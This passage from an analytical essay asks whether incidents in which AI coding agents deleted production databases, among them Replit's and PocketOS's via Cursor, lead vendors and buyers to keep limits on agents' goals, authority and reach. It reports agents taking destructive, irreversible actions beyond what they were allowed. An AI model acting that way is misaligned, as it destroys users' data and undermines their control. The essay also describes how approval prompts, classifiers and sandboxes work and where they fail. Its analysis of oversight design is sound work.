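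However, Cursor also steered customers away from a limit. When its agent asked to run a terminal command, the approval card included a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". A reply in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* explains that anyone who clicked Run or pressed Enter without unticking it moved to the freer mode and stayed there. The customer in that thread believed the stricter setting was failing to save. Cursor's staff told Boudreaux that the box was "an intentional nudge".

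Cursor's freer mode still has limits. In Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on the customer's approved list run immediately, and other commands run in a sandbox if they can. A classifier like Claude Code's screens the rest. For a customer who approves everything without reading, this is probably safer than the old prompts. But the customer in the thread had deliberately chosen an approved list and lost it by pressing Enter. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), Cursor's documentation describes approved lists and the classifier as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries.

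The third premise is therefore more convincing for limits that a server or operating system enforces than for prompts. Every prompt slows the customer down, so a vendor has a reason to remove it.

### When freer agents do more work

Narayanan and Kapoor support their view with the history of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, fell behind and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results. If coding agents follow the same pattern, buyers will stay with the vendor whose agents lose less data, even if another vendor's agents finish more tasks.

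The comparison has a weakness, because Cruise fell behind partly after it lost its licence, and coding agents need no licence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that companies often compete by neglecting safety when others bear the cost and customers can't easily judge the product. Coding agents fit that description fairly well. Vendors' contracts leave most of the loss with the customer, and some of it can fall on the customer's own customers, as it did on the rental firms that used PocketOS.

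Freer agents also seem to do more work. Anthropic reports that among companies on its Team and Enterprise plans, users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposals to add code to a project). Some of the difference may reflect which users chose the mode. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to turn off the checks entirely. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* argues that companies won't give agents up after a loss because "The productivity gains are too significant". Snowflake sells data storage, including the backups it recommends in the same post.

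Still, a limit doesn't have to slow an agent down. An agent that works on a test copy can run all night, while one that needs approval for each command stops at the first prompt. Large companies have also been slower to accept the freer mode. In August Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise customers within about a month, but on 22 October it was still promising to email administrators before making the change. The default reached every plan by 12 November, a delay of weeks. Incidents seem to durably raise demand for limits that barely slow work, but it is doubtful that they do so for other limits.

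### Two rival conclusions

One rival view is that buyers want a bounded environment and easy undo so they can let the agent run freely. Abdelwahab of Railway states the design rule as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Snowflake offers an extreme version of easy undo, a backup that nobody, including the account's administrator, can change or delete. This view explains why Lemkin returned to Replit and why iFood gives a cheap model an isolated copy of the code.

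The rival view partly agrees with the argument it opposes. Keeping an agent away from the live database limits its reach, so an agent confined to a test copy is bounded by the definition used here. The two views differ on goals and authority. If the four-premise argument is right, buyers will also want agents that do narrower jobs or ask permission more often, whereas on the rival view they will relax both limits as soon as the surroundings are safe.

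The main problem with the environment view is that some damage occurs outside any environment the buyer controls. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation*, "Some real-world actions may not have an undo button". Agents that sell, hire or negotiate will take many such actions.

The other rival view is that attention fades and people choose convenience. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay quoted by Willison (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that organisations gradually "lower their guard" because "it worked last time". The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for organisations that get away with ignoring a safety rule until ignoring it becomes normal, and people have used it to help explain the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Rehberger is mainly concerned with vendors that trust a model's output even when an attacker may have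 influenced it, but organisations can become complacent about agents' mistakes in the same way.

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) writes that as agents became more reliable, he stopped reviewing every line they wrote, even for production systems. He compares this to using a service built by another team at a large company without reading its code. But the other team has a reputation to lose, and he notes that "Claude Code does not have a professional reputation!" He worries that each success makes him more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

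On this view, limits should decay, but Replit's separate databases have lasted, probably because nobody has to remember them. A prompt needs someone's attention every time it appears, while a server that blocks a command will keep blocking it after everyone has forgotten why. If so, the limits vendors built while attention was high can remain after it fades. Willison's relaxation may also be partly justified, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking.

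### Goal, authority and reach after a year

Limits on goals fail the test. Replit requires a budget for each run of its Routines (tasks an agent repeats on a schedule), but this budget, like the one in Missions, does little to prevent a deletion. In other respects, goals have become broader since July 2025. Replit sells Missions, and Factory invites customers to type "Build me a CRM", a whole system for managing customer records. No vendor has publicly responded to a deletion by narrowing what its agents may be asked to achieve. Vendors had little reason to, because a narrower goal would not have helped. Crane's agent already had a routine task, and the Reddit developer's instructions were already specific.

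Limits on agents' authority have a mixed record. In March 2026 Anthropic still called its approval prompts "a safe default", but by 14 August, thirteen months after the Replit deletion, they were no longer the default on most plans. Cursor's documentation listed Auto-review as the default by 23 June, two months after a Cursor agent deleted the PocketOS database. Requiring a person to approve each action has therefore failed as a default. There is somewhat more evidence of customer demand for it, since customers like Boudreaux still insist on it and about a fifth of the developers in one survey refused blanket permission. But no survey asked the same people before and after an incident.

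The classifiers that replaced the prompts also limit agents' authority, and they are now on by default. They arrived only in 2026, so it is too early to apply the test. Vendors also introduced them to reduce interruptions. Cursor said its version would let customers have the agent "run longer with fewer interruptions". Replit promised its plan mode in response to the deletion, and the mode is still available in its editor, but customers have to turn it on.

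In the clearest case, Replit's, limits on what an agent can reach have lasted. In November 2026, sixteen months after the deletion, Replit's *Development and production* stated that "Agent is not able to modify the production database". The limit came directly from the incident, applies by default and has remained in place through several generations of models.

Cursor's sandbox is less certain evidence of lasting demand for bounded agents. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command in version 2.0 could change only the open project and a temporary folder and had no network access, and the agent needed the user's approval to leave the sandbox. Auto-review kept the sandbox but lets a classifier approve commands that can't run inside it, and it skips the sandbox on computers that don't support it. The limits on what sandboxed commands can reach have lasted, but the agent no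 longer always needs the user's approval to leave the sandbox. The record covers less than a year, and nothing ties the sandbox to a particular incident.

One vendor's response to one incident is a small sample, and it shows more about supply than demand. Replit imposed the separation on every customer, including some who wanted the old arrangement back, so this case doesn't show how many would have chosen it.

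### Two products for the teapot shop

Suppose the owner of the teapot shop is choosing between two agents that differ only in how they handle deletions. One asks her before every deletion. The other never asks, but she can undo any deletion in its service for 48 hours.

Suppose her agent makes 5,000 deletions a year, or 20 per working day. Each prompt costs her 50 cents in lost time, so the asking product costs her $2,500 a year. One deletion in 10,000 would destroy something she needs, an average of one mistake every two years. She reads prompts carefully enough to refuse 90% of the mistakes. The undo product lets her recover from only 80%, because she sometimes notices too late, or the deletion has effects elsewhere that restoring the data cannot reverse. These numbers are invented, and the 90% is generous to the asking product, since Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous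 commands.

A customer first estimates that a lasting loss would cost her $10,000. After reading about PocketOS and learning that a deletion can also destroy the backups, she raises her estimate to $100,000. A year later, her estimate has fallen to $20,000.

| Her estimate of one lasting loss | Asking product (interruptions + expected loss) | Undo product (expected loss) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
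| $10,000, before the news | $2,500 + $500 = $3,000 | $1,000 | Undo |
| $100,000, after the news | $2,500 + $5,000 = $7,500 | $10,000 | Asking |
| $20,000, a year later | $2,500 + $1,000 = $3,500 | $2,000 | Undo |

To find where the choice changes, let k be the cost of one prompt, p the chance that a deletion is a mistake and L the cost of a lasting loss. Let c be the share of mistakes she catches at the prompt, and s the share that undo rescues. The asking product is cheaper only if

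k < p × L × (c − s)

With her numbers, that requires L to be above $50,000. An incident that raised her estimate of L from $10,000 to $40,000 would worry her but not change what she buys. One that raised it to $100,000 would change her choice for as long as the estimate stayed above $50,000.

The number of deletions isn't in the formula, so a busier agent alone doesn't affect her choice, but the cost of a prompt does. If the agent runs overnight, stops at 11 p.m. to ask a question, and gets her answer at 8 a.m., she loses nine hours of its work. If each prompt cost $5 instead of 50 cents, her estimate of a loss would have to exceed $500,000 to justify asking. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would also raise the threshold tenfold.

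If c is no greater than s, the asking product can never be cheaper, however large the loss. An owner who refused only 13.6% of bad deletions would do better with undo, and a frightening story should make her more eager to buy it. This is the best argument for the environment view, but it fails for actions that nobody can reverse. For those, s is zero, and if c is 90%, asking is worthwhile once a loss would cost more than about $5,600. That supports a third product, which asks only about actions it can't undo. Lemkin's plan to keep tight control over bank transfers follows the same reasoning.

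The table doesn't show why her estimate fell to $20,000. She may have set up a backup that no agent can delete, which actually reduced the cost of a loss. Returning to the undo product is then a sound decision, even if she has forgotten about PocketOS. Or she may just have stopped thinking about PocketOS. A loss would then still cost her $100,000, and the undo product's expected cost would be $2,500 a year higher than that of the product she gave up. Sales alone would look the same to a vendor in both cases.
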